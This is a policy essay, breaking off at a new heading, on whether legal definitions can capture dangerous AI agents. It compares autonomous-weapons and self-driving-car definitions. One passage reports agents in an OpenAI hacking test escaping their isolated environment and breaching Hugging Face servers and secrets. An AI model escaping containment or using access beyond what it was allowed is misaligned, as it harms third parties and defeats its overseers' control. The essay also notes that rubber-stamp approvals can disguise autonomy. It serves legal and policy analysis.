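# Can legal definitions pick out dangerous AI agents?

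## What a legal definition must do and what makes an AI agent dangerous

A legal definition states what a term in a law means. Legislators attach duties to the defined term. For example, anyone who sells a "medical device" must test it, and anyone who drives a "motor vehicle" must hold a licence. The definition therefore determines which people and companies have those duties. A firm whose product falls outside the definition can ignore the rest of the statute, however well drafted it is.

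Legislators now face this drafting problem with AI agents. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, usually with software tools, without a person directing each step. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how companies already use agents to produce software, run business activities and handle personal errands. The European Union passed its general AI statute, the AI Act, before that use became widespread, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent". Most agents still count as "AI systems" under the Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but most of its duties apply only to a narrower class of "high-risk" systems. The maker of an agent that counts as an AI system but not as a high-risk one therefore has few duties under the Act.

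Diplomats and regulators have already tried to define autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, and much of the evidence on what works comes from those attempts.

### How definitions fail

Over-inclusion means covering systems that do not pose the risk the law is about. New York City faced this problem when its City Council set up a task force in 2017 on the city's use of automated decision systems. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, reports that one city agency objected at a hearing that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas, and that by the end of its eighteen-month term the task force had narrowed its goal from examining how the city used such systems to working out which systems deserved oversight.

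Vagueness is a different fault. Nobody can tell in advance whether a vague definition covers a particular case. The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office, but it does not make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* raises this problem in its account of a security incident, nicknamed "RubyGems", that OpenAI had not formally reported, although the AI Office knew about it.

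The best example of under-inclusion, the error of missing things that do pose the risk, is in American gun law. Since 1934 a federal statute has defined a machinegun as a weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an accessory that lets a rifle slide back and forth, so that the recoil keeps knocking the trigger against the shooter's stationary finger. A rifle with one fires 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with 700 to 950 for a military M16 in automatic mode and about 60 for an ordinary person pulling the trigger of a semiautomatic rifle. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks to kill 58 people, and the federal firearms agency then declared the devices machineguns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held six to three that they do not meet the statute's definition.

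The majority gave two reasons. The trigger resets between shots, so each shot is a separate function of the trigger. The shooter must also keep pushing the rifle forward with the other hand, which the majority considered enough manual input to stop the fire from being "automatic". The second reason matters for rules on autonomous machines. A steady push, requiring no decision about any particular shot, took the weapon out of the definition even though it still fires at close to a machinegun's rate. Definitions of autonomous systems often contain a human-involvement criterion, which depends on whether a person intervenes, monitors or decides, so a system could fall outside them in the same way, through human input that involves no decision about its particular actions.

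Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling made the law "readily evadable". Evasion is deliberate under-inclusion, in which someone changes a system, its label or its paperwork so that it falls outside the definition but stays as dangerous as before. The majority replied that a law is not useless merely because it covers less than its purpose would suggest, and that Congress could have tied the definition to rate of fire. Justice Alito, who sided with the majority, conceded that the legislators of 1934 would have seen no material difference between the two weapons, but he thought the text left no choice. Courts that follow the text this closely will not correct a definition that names the wrong feature.

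### Six requirements

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett lists what a legal definition has to achieve and traces each item either to higher-ranking law in the EU and the US or to good drafting practice. Schuett warns that the list is probably not exhaustive.

| Requirement | What it asks of the definition | Legal origin |
|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusion | Leave out cases that need no regulation, given the law's objective | Proportionality |
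| No under-inclusion | Take in the cases that should be in | Effectiveness |
| Precision | Make it possible to determine clearly whether a case falls inside | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Understandability | Follow ordinary language, so that non-experts can in principle apply it | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Practicability | Allow a decision with little effort, from information that is typically available | Good legislative practice |
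| Flexibility | Rely on elements that technical progress is unlikely to change | Good legislative practice |

Proportionality here means a measure may not go further than its objective requires. The vagueness doctrine lets American courts strike down a statute if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.

Schuett checked existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" against the list and found that they did badly. They are far too broad, because they cover game-playing programs, which achieve goals but clearly need no regulation. Many are vague, because they define "intelligence" in terms of a "goal", which is also hard to define. Some are also too narrow. A self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians does not achieve its goals, so a definition based on achieving goals would leave it out. Definitions of agents can be too narrow in the same way, since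 an agent that pursues a goal clumsily may do more damage than a competent one.

Schuett would drop the term "AI" and define a law's scope by the risks the law is meant to reduce. Judges already cope with many imprecise words in statutes, but he argues that "AI" is extremely vague even by comparison, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it.

The requirements can also conflict with one another. An influential definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, lists systems that produce "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This wording is fairly precise, but O'Shaughnessy notes that it arguably leaves out the programs that later emerged to generate pictures and prose. The drafters of the EU's version had to add "content". Schuett's table does not list evasion separately, but a definition can fit every system on the market when it becomes law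 and still fail a year later if companies redesign their systems to avoid it.

### Construction, capability and job

Drafters can pick out a machine by how engineers build it, by what it can do, or by what people use it for.

A technology-based definition classifies a system by how it was built, such as by the technique or computing power used. Schuett's example is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He defines it as "learning a policy from reward signals that maximizes a value function". Developers know whether they used this technique, so the definition is precise and easy to apply. But it also covers a harmless program that learned a board game this way, and it misses dangerous systems built by other methods.

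A capability-based definition classifies a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Schuett's example is the ability to sense and manipulate the physical environment. Industrial robots and vending machines both have that ability, though their risks are very different. He regards such definitions as mostly precise, because a machine either can move things or cannot. That reasoning works for robot arms, but much less well for an artificial mind "smarter than any human", as Sanders describes it in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Defining a machinegun by its rate of fire, the alternative that the majority in *Cargill* mentioned, would have been capability-based and easy to test.

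A function-based definition classifies a system by the job it does or is meant to do. One example is facial recognition, the automatic processing of images of faces to identify, verify or categorise people. Schuett judges the function-based approach the best of the three at avoiding over-inclusion, because the risk that worries a legislator is often tied to the job. The approach is harder to apply to agents, because a general-purpose agent has no fixed job until a user gives it one. If the test is what the maker intended, the maker's own product description becomes evidence about whether the law applies.

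(Terminology varies. O'Shaughnessy uses "capability-based" for any definition by specific technical competencies, as opposed to one that compares machines with human intelligence.)

### Four properties of agentic systems

Before choosing among these approaches a drafter needs to know what the definition is supposed to find. The most useful account comes from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They decline to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics instead, each a matter of degree, which increase a system's agency "particularly in combination":

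- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long period.

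They illustrate this with a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes up the result. Given the topic, a more agentic system does these steps itself, so the user no longer chooses which papers count as relevant.

With the words "as if" in the third item, Chan and colleagues avoid any claim about consciousness or inner experience. A system is goal-directed in this sense if it behaves as though it were trying to bring about an outcome. In practice, the sign of this is that it changes course when the first route is blocked, though measuring this is hard. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, so they count as autonomous and not agentic. A law that defined its target as "autonomous systems" would therefore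 cover many factory robots.

Some critics object that any talk of machine agency relieves humans of responsibility. Chan and colleagues reply that developers and companies remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for a negligent hire. Legal definitions likewise describe the machine while the law places the duty on a person or firm.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used these four properties to choose products for a public database. It included 67 systems and excluded products whose agency did not meaningfully exceed that of an ordinary chatbot, ChatGPT-4o. It also allowed a discretionary exception for systems that the criteria would otherwise have excluded. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 systems and uses substantially revised criteria. Researchers can work with that much judgement and revision, but it would be harder for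 a company that faces a fine.

### Why the combination is dangerous

Each property is common in software that nobody considers dangerous. A thermostat acts directly on the world, a chess engine optimizes only for winning and looks many moves ahead, and a chatbot accepts very vague requests.

The four properties are dangerous in combination because each removes a limit on the harm the others can cause. An underspecified goal leaves the means open, including some the operator would have forbidden. This hardly matters if the system gives up at the first obstacle, but a goal-directed system looks for another way. Planning adds routes whose early steps look innocent and pay off only later. If the system also acts directly, nobody sees the bad step before it takes effect. Removing any one of the four properties sharply reduces the risk, because a person reads the plan, the search stops, or the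 instructions rule out the bad route.

The openness that makes an AI agent dangerous also makes it valuable to customers. Chan and colleagues observe that a more agentic system searches a larger space of solutions and may find better ones than a person would, which gives companies a strong incentive to build it. Schuett describes the danger in reinforcement learning, where a system given only its main goal may ignore everything else and disturb its surroundings as it pursues that goal.

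How much harm an agent does depends on what it can access. When Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, the agent sold metal cubes below cost. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues, who retell the episode, call the financial losses trivial. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 case in which an agent with direct access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the computer unusable.

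The July 2026 incident was much more serious. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The research firms METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI itself. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion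 on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI describes the actions as unintended, a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test. The company also found that the agents behaved worst when their task might be impossible and they had a lot of time, Forlini reports, which is roughly what one would expect from the four properties.

Whether OpenAI owed European regulators a report depends on the AI Act's scope, and hardly at all on how dangerous the agents were. The Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI says it never did that with the research model that drove the attack. Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be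 Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, holds that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

### Six systems to test a definition against

A definition meant for dangerous agents should give the right answer on six cases, four of which it ought to leave alone.

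| System | Open-ended goal | Acts directly | Goal-directed | Plans far ahead | Should be covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Barely | No | No |
| Scheduled script that emails overdue invoices | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | No | Yes | Within the game | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Yes | No | Somewhat | Somewhat | No |
| Coding agent that works for hours with tools and no approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
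| The same coding agent in disguise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the four harmless systems exposes a particular drafting mistake. The thermostat takes in information and acts on its surroundings to reach a set objective, so it meets any definition that requires only those features. The invoice script can run for years unsupervised, so it meets a definition based on the absence of human involvement, even though a programmer specified every step. The chess engine has three of the properties to some degree and lacks only an effect on anything beyond the board, so words like "plans" and "pursues goals" are not enough to exclude it.

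The chatbot is the hardest case to classify. It can do harm, but mostly through people who act on what it writes, whereas an agent can do the harm itself, as Casper and colleagues put it. Other laws may have good reason to cover chatbots. For this law, a definition based only on the model cannot distinguish the chatbot from the coding agent, because both may run on the same model. They differ in the scaffold, the software around a model that runs it in a loop and gives it tools, memory and permissions.

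The coding agent is long-horizon, meaning that it can plan and carry out work that takes many steps, or that would take a person hours or days. Its operator can disguise it in two ways. One is to have an employee click "approve" at every step without reading. Like the shooter's forward hand on a bump stock, the employee provides human input but no judgement. The other is to split the job into short runs, each starting from the notes the last one left, so that no single run looks long.

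Both arrangements can be legitimate. An employee who reads the steps and sometimes refuses one makes the agent safer, and a law that ignored this would give companies no reason to pay for the review. Engineers also split long jobs into short runs to reduce cost and improve reliability. But a company's logs can look the same whether the employee reviewed the steps carefully or approved them without reading.

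## Autonomous weapons defined by selecting and engaging targets

Governments have tried for more than a decade to define autonomous weapons. Since 2014 diplomats have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Most of the resulting definitions classify a weapon as autonomous if it picks a target and attacks it without human intervention.

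### Three versions of the wording

The Pentagon wrote the most influential version of this definition in 2012. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new edition kept the 2012 definition and does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones. In 2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The review was still under way in August, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

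The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published its own definition in 2021, covering weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In the ICRC's account, a person switches on the weapon, which later strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the heat and shape of a vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen.

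The UN version comes from a Group of Governmental Experts, in which the treaty's member states work by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

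The experts adopted a final version early on September 5, 2026, as paragraph 25 of their report. Shortly before, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said for the record that states should read the words "is capable of" as applying to the whole paragraph. The designer's purpose and the weapon's primary function are irrelevant, and the group had considered proposals for a test based on them but had not adopted any.

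So the UN definition is partly function-based and partly capability-based. It describes a function, but a weapon only has to be capable of that function to qualify. Delegations had argued over this point on September 1, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel preferred components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage targets, which would tie the definition to the components' purpose. Norway, Canada and Belgium backed a British proposal to keep "can".

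### "Select", "engage" and "without intervention"

In the US directive, target selection means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. An operator can therefore select a group without picking out each member. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. A missile that an operator sends against that formation is "semi-autonomous", the Pentagon's term for a weapon intended to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone sent out to destroy any tank of that model is autonomous. A pending U.S. Senate bill, S.4697, defines semi-autonomous weapons in almost the same words as the directive.

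The UN text similarly excludes a weapon from the definition if a person determines the specific target or group, but not if the person sets only the characteristics of possible targets. Norway's delegate gave an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate as an example of a specific target, and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" as an example of a specific group. But Norway thought the definition would still cover a weapon whose operator had named three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield. The chair's later explanation seems to exclude more weapons, since he would count as a group any grouping that the attackers themselves determined.

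Groups also change after launch. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

Lawyers care about who selects the target because the laws of war require attackers to verify their targets. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and singling out the actual person or object. Because the duty applies to that particular person or object, Sari argues, nobody can complete it when they switch on a weapon that has yet to find its target.

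"Engage" is simpler. The directive doesn't define the word separately, but it describes an "unintended engagement" as a use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The directive also covers non-lethal force. At the UN, Israel and Greece wanted the definition to specify "lethal force". Belgium objected that this could exclude weapons with no inherently lethal capability, and Norway, Canada and Denmark preferred plain "force". The December draft already had a clause that kept a weapon within the definition even if it was used only to injure people or destroy objects.

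"Without intervention" is the human-involvement criterion. A person always builds the weapon, decides to use it and launches it, so the definition has to specify which human acts count. The Pentagon counts only acts after activation, and the December draft counts only acts "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identifying, selecting and engaging. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that an operator watches and can stop is still autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input. This avoids the loophole that the US Supreme Court left open for bump stocks. A weapon is excluded if a person chooses its target.

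### Definitions that no existing weapon meets

Britain's Ministry of Defence used to have a much narrower definition. Its doctrine called a system "autonomous" only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and could then choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. Higher-level intent is what a commander wants to achieve, rather than the steps for achieving it. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of most other governments, and the ministry no longer uses it.

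China gave the UN experts a list of five characteristics in 2018. On that list, a lethal autonomous weapon:

- carries a payload sufficient to kill
- operates with no human intervention or control during the whole task
- cannot be stopped once it has started
- kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected

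Both definitions are based on capabilities, and both probably covered no weapon in service when they were written. A missile that homes in on radar signals does not meet the British definition because it cannot understand why its commander wants the radar destroyed, and it does not meet the Chinese one because it does not learn. Armies also have good reason not to build a weapon with all five of China's characteristics, since they could not call it off and it would endanger their own troops. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, so a military power would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on this class. In a 2022 paper, China used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and left the others to be regulated.

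The word "understands" would make the old British test very hard to apply in court, because it is disputed whether an AI agent built on a language model understands anything. But the test did at least concern open-ended goals and the choice of means, which "select and engage" does not mention. A language-model agent can take a loosely worded order and work out the steps, which Chan and colleagues call underspecification. Scale AI already promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions", and according to Just Security, it is unclear where this would fall among the Pentagon's categories.

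In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions from states and international bodies, including the ICRC and NATO. They found that the definitions focus on different aspects of the weapons and so lead to different approaches to the legal and ethical problems. In their view, this makes it harder for states to agree on rules, or on whether anyone should use the weapons at all. They identified autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of use as the aspects that matter.

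Under Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition, an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its internal states in pursuit of a goal, in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. It must also be deployed to use physical force, and be able to identify, select or attack a target by itself. The ability to learn is optional. The definition doesn't require the absence of human control either, because Taddeo and Blanchard treat control as a fact about how people operate the weapon. Their definition is more precise about autonomy than the Pentagon's, but a procurement officer would find it harder to apply, since almost any computer changes its internal states.

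### Four weapons

The table applies the three "select and engage" definitions to four cases to show which machines they cover. None of the four, in its ordinary form, meets the British or the Chinese test.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC definition | UN text of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine set off by pressure | Outside, because the directive excludes mines | Inside | Probably outside |
| Ship's automatic close-in gun | Inside, but usually exempt from senior review | Inside | Inside |
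| Loitering munition that finds its own target | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Software that recommends targets to a person who approves them | Semi-autonomous if part of a weapon system | Outside | Outside |

A landmine contains no computer, but it fits the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon because its pressure plate is a sensor and a certain weight is its target profile. The ICRC has accepted that mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons. The UN text adds the verb "identify", which a pressure plate hardly does. In den Bosch put that verb back into the draft around the start of 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In September, some states wanted to keep a weapon inside the definition unless a person had also determined the moment of engagement. China's delegate pointed out that weapons that wait for something to set them off have existed since the First World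 War, and that their operators can never know that moment in advance. He feared that the change would bring in many weapons that are not autonomous.

A mine kills, needs no operator, cannot be called off and does not distinguish between victims, which are four of the five characteristics on China's list. It lacks only the fifth, the ability to learn. Leaving mines out does little harm in practice because other treaties restrict them.

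A close-in gun such as the American Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles. Its radar detects an incoming object, its computer uses the object's speed and course to determine whether it is a threat, and the gun fires. In automatic mode the crew only watches. All three definitions cover this kind of gun. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development", which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's definition, because the US Navy has had the Phalanx since 1980.

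A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy has hunted radar transmitters in this way since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Other models, such as early versions of the American Switchblade 600, are not, because an operator flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control only in the final dive.

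Establishing whether a weapon acted autonomously can be harder than defining autonomy. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating troops without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish. An inspector who examined the drone could perhaps find out what it was able to do, but not whether a person had chosen the targets in that attack.

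Software that recommends targets is the case closest to an AI agent. It may search surveillance data for weeks and produce its own ranked list. The US directive treats finding, tracking and ranking potential targets as semi-autonomous functions if an operator keeps control over selecting them. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that runs in an office and sends its list to a separate air force. Under the UN text, the person who approves a name on the list has determined the specific target.

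"Select and engage" therefore covers the last two steps of an attack, regardless of what led up to them. A weapon can meet the definition without any long-term planning, as the ship's gun does, while a system that plans a whole campaign falls outside it if it passes each target to a person. The definition captures direct impact, one of the four properties that Chan and colleagues describe, and mostly leaves out the other three. That may be right for a treaty about the decision to kill, but the phrase would be a poor model for a law on AI agents generally.

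### Exemptions for defensive systems

An incoming missile may arrive seconds after radar detects it, so no navy would accept a rule that required its crew to approve every shot at one. The Pentagon counts defensive guns as autonomous weapons but exempts them from a review by senior officials. Normally, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. A weapon is exempt from this review if an operator supervises it, it attacks only equipment and not people, and its job is local defence against attacks too fast or too numerous for slower methods.

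The 2012 edition limited this exemption to defending bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 edition also covers defending remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles and vessels, so a supervised gun can now protect a robot boat without the review. The duties to test the weapon and preserve human judgement still apply.

The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, and the directive requires officials to document that intention. Someone could evade the limits by changing the gun's settings so that it fires at other targets. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a review of any weapon that also has an autonomous mode outside the exemptions, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

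The UN experts did not settle which older systems to exempt. Their December draft mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. The group declined to adopt a test of primary function, which would have let states easily exclude defensive guns. Türkiye then stated for the record that it reads a paragraph on human control as still allowing a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person has authorised in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation".

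### When approval takes seconds

The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack without help. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who watches and can intervene, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the directive. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must approve each attack. That requirement makes the drone semi-autonomous in use, as Just Security points out, though its abilities have not changed.

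The phrase "is capable of" in the UN text should stop an army from avoiding the definition by relabelling a weapon like the Altius, because the drone can still act alone. But the text also excludes a system when personnel determine the specific target, which partly undoes that effect. Read literally, the definition could exclude the Altius on a mission where an operator chooses each target and cover it on the next mission if the operator doesn't.

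None of the definitions sets a standard for how carefully a person must choose a target. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers told Abraham that they spent about twenty seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

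If the officers' account is accurate, the software did most of the selecting, but it was not an autonomous weapon under any of the three definitions because a person approved each name. An army could therefore avoid the rules on autonomous weapons by adding an approval button to a system that would otherwise be covered. Employers can likewise satisfy a requirement for human review of hiring software by having someone quickly click to approve its decisions.

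A minimum time for approval would not solve the problem, because the time needed depends on the decision. Twenty seconds may be plenty to confirm that a fast object on radar is a missile, while an hour may be too little to establish who is inside a house. An officer could also let the time pass without reading anything. Cameras in cars can check that a driver is watching the road, but a camera could not show whether an officer had weighed the evidence. It would be more useful to know what evidence the officer saw, whether anyone was free to refuse, and how often they did.

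### Human control as a duty

Campaigners respond to this problem by taking the quality of human control out of the definition and making it an obligation. The British group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In *Box I* (2025), the campaign Stop Killer Robots urged states to keep the definition broad and to put meaningful human control among the rules that apply to the weapons.

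If a treaty defined autonomous weapons as those that lack meaningful human control, an army that claimed to have such control would be claiming that the treaty did not apply to its weapon. The army would then have no duty under the treaty to test the weapon, keep records or submit to a review. If the treaty instead required such control, it would cover the weapon from the start, and the army would have to show that it exercised control.

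The December draft follows this plan. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to secure it. Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks that a weapon can make on its own. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people must be able to deactivate it in time. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and asked states to keep the detailed measures on control in a separate paragraph. It also called for an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft did not contain.

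The main weakness of this solution is that the duty applies only to weapons that already meet the definition. Under the December draft, states should guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only for autonomous weapons, in which nobody approves individual targets. The officer who has twenty seconds for each name is much more exposed to this bias, yet the measure does not cover the officer's software.

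The US directive does better here because it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. The phrase is deliberately vague. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgement varies with the circumstances. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Such a broad duty covers more systems, but it leaves the armed forces to decide what it means.

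Moving human control from the definition into the duties also moves the political dispute to the duties. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the September report kept the definition and the statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to provisions with wide support, and the final version doesn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The ICRC had called the requirements on testing and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. Later that month, Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, according to the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

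### The November 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's member states met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the experts' work. A majority wanted to open negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to be finished by 2028. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the conference works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

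*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of talks. The majority gave up its demand for a protocol and offered to negotiate "an instrument" with "prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

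States agreed that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. They refused a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

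Disagreement over definitions seems to have played little part. Løvold and Jurist both describe a dispute about legal force and whether new rules are needed at all, but the decisive talks took place behind closed doors, so their accounts may be incomplete. Russia and the United States had both accepted paragraph 25 in September. This was a real change from a year earlier, when Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, named the definition as one of the main disagreements, and Just Security still blamed it in part for the talks' slow progress.

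The agreement may be weaker than it looks, because states accepted the definition in a report that creates no obligations. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that paragraph 25 is merely "descriptive", and the paragraph allows for later changes. Governments have little reason to dispute which weapons a definition covers until it determines their binding duties. If the experts propose binding rules in 2028, states that want to protect their ship's guns and loitering munitions from regulation will probably seek to reopen the paragraph.

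## Self-driving vehicles defined by who does the driving

Rules on self-driving cars also depend on what is left for a person to do. The main definitions come from SAE International, a professional association of vehicle engineers, which first issued its standard J3016 in January 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 for none to Level 5 for a system that can do all the driving anywhere. The standard is voluntary, but American regulators have written its levels into their own rules, so a company's legal duties now change between Level 2 and Level 3.

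### How SAE J3016 assigns a level

The standard begins with the "dynamic driving task", meaning what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. According to the *Order to Adopt*, which contains the 2026 rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, recognising and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights, horn or gestures. It leaves out strategic choices such as the destination and the time of the trip, so a car can be fully self-driving even if a person always tells it where to go.

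A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part or all of this task "on a sustained basis". SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance because they intervene only for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. Without this requirement, many ordinary new cars would count as automated.

The "fallback" is what has to happen when the system fails or reaches conditions it cannot handle. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". The "operational design domain" is the conditions in which the maker designed the system to work, such as certain roads, times of day or weather.

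The level then depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who responds when the system fails, and whether the system works only under certain conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Limited |
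| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The legal boundary runs between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may do all the steering and braking on a trip, but the person has to watch the road throughout and is still the driver. At Level 3 the person may stop watching, but must take over when the system signals. Regulators call Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems" and the two levels below them "driver assistance".

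### Design intent instead of driving skill

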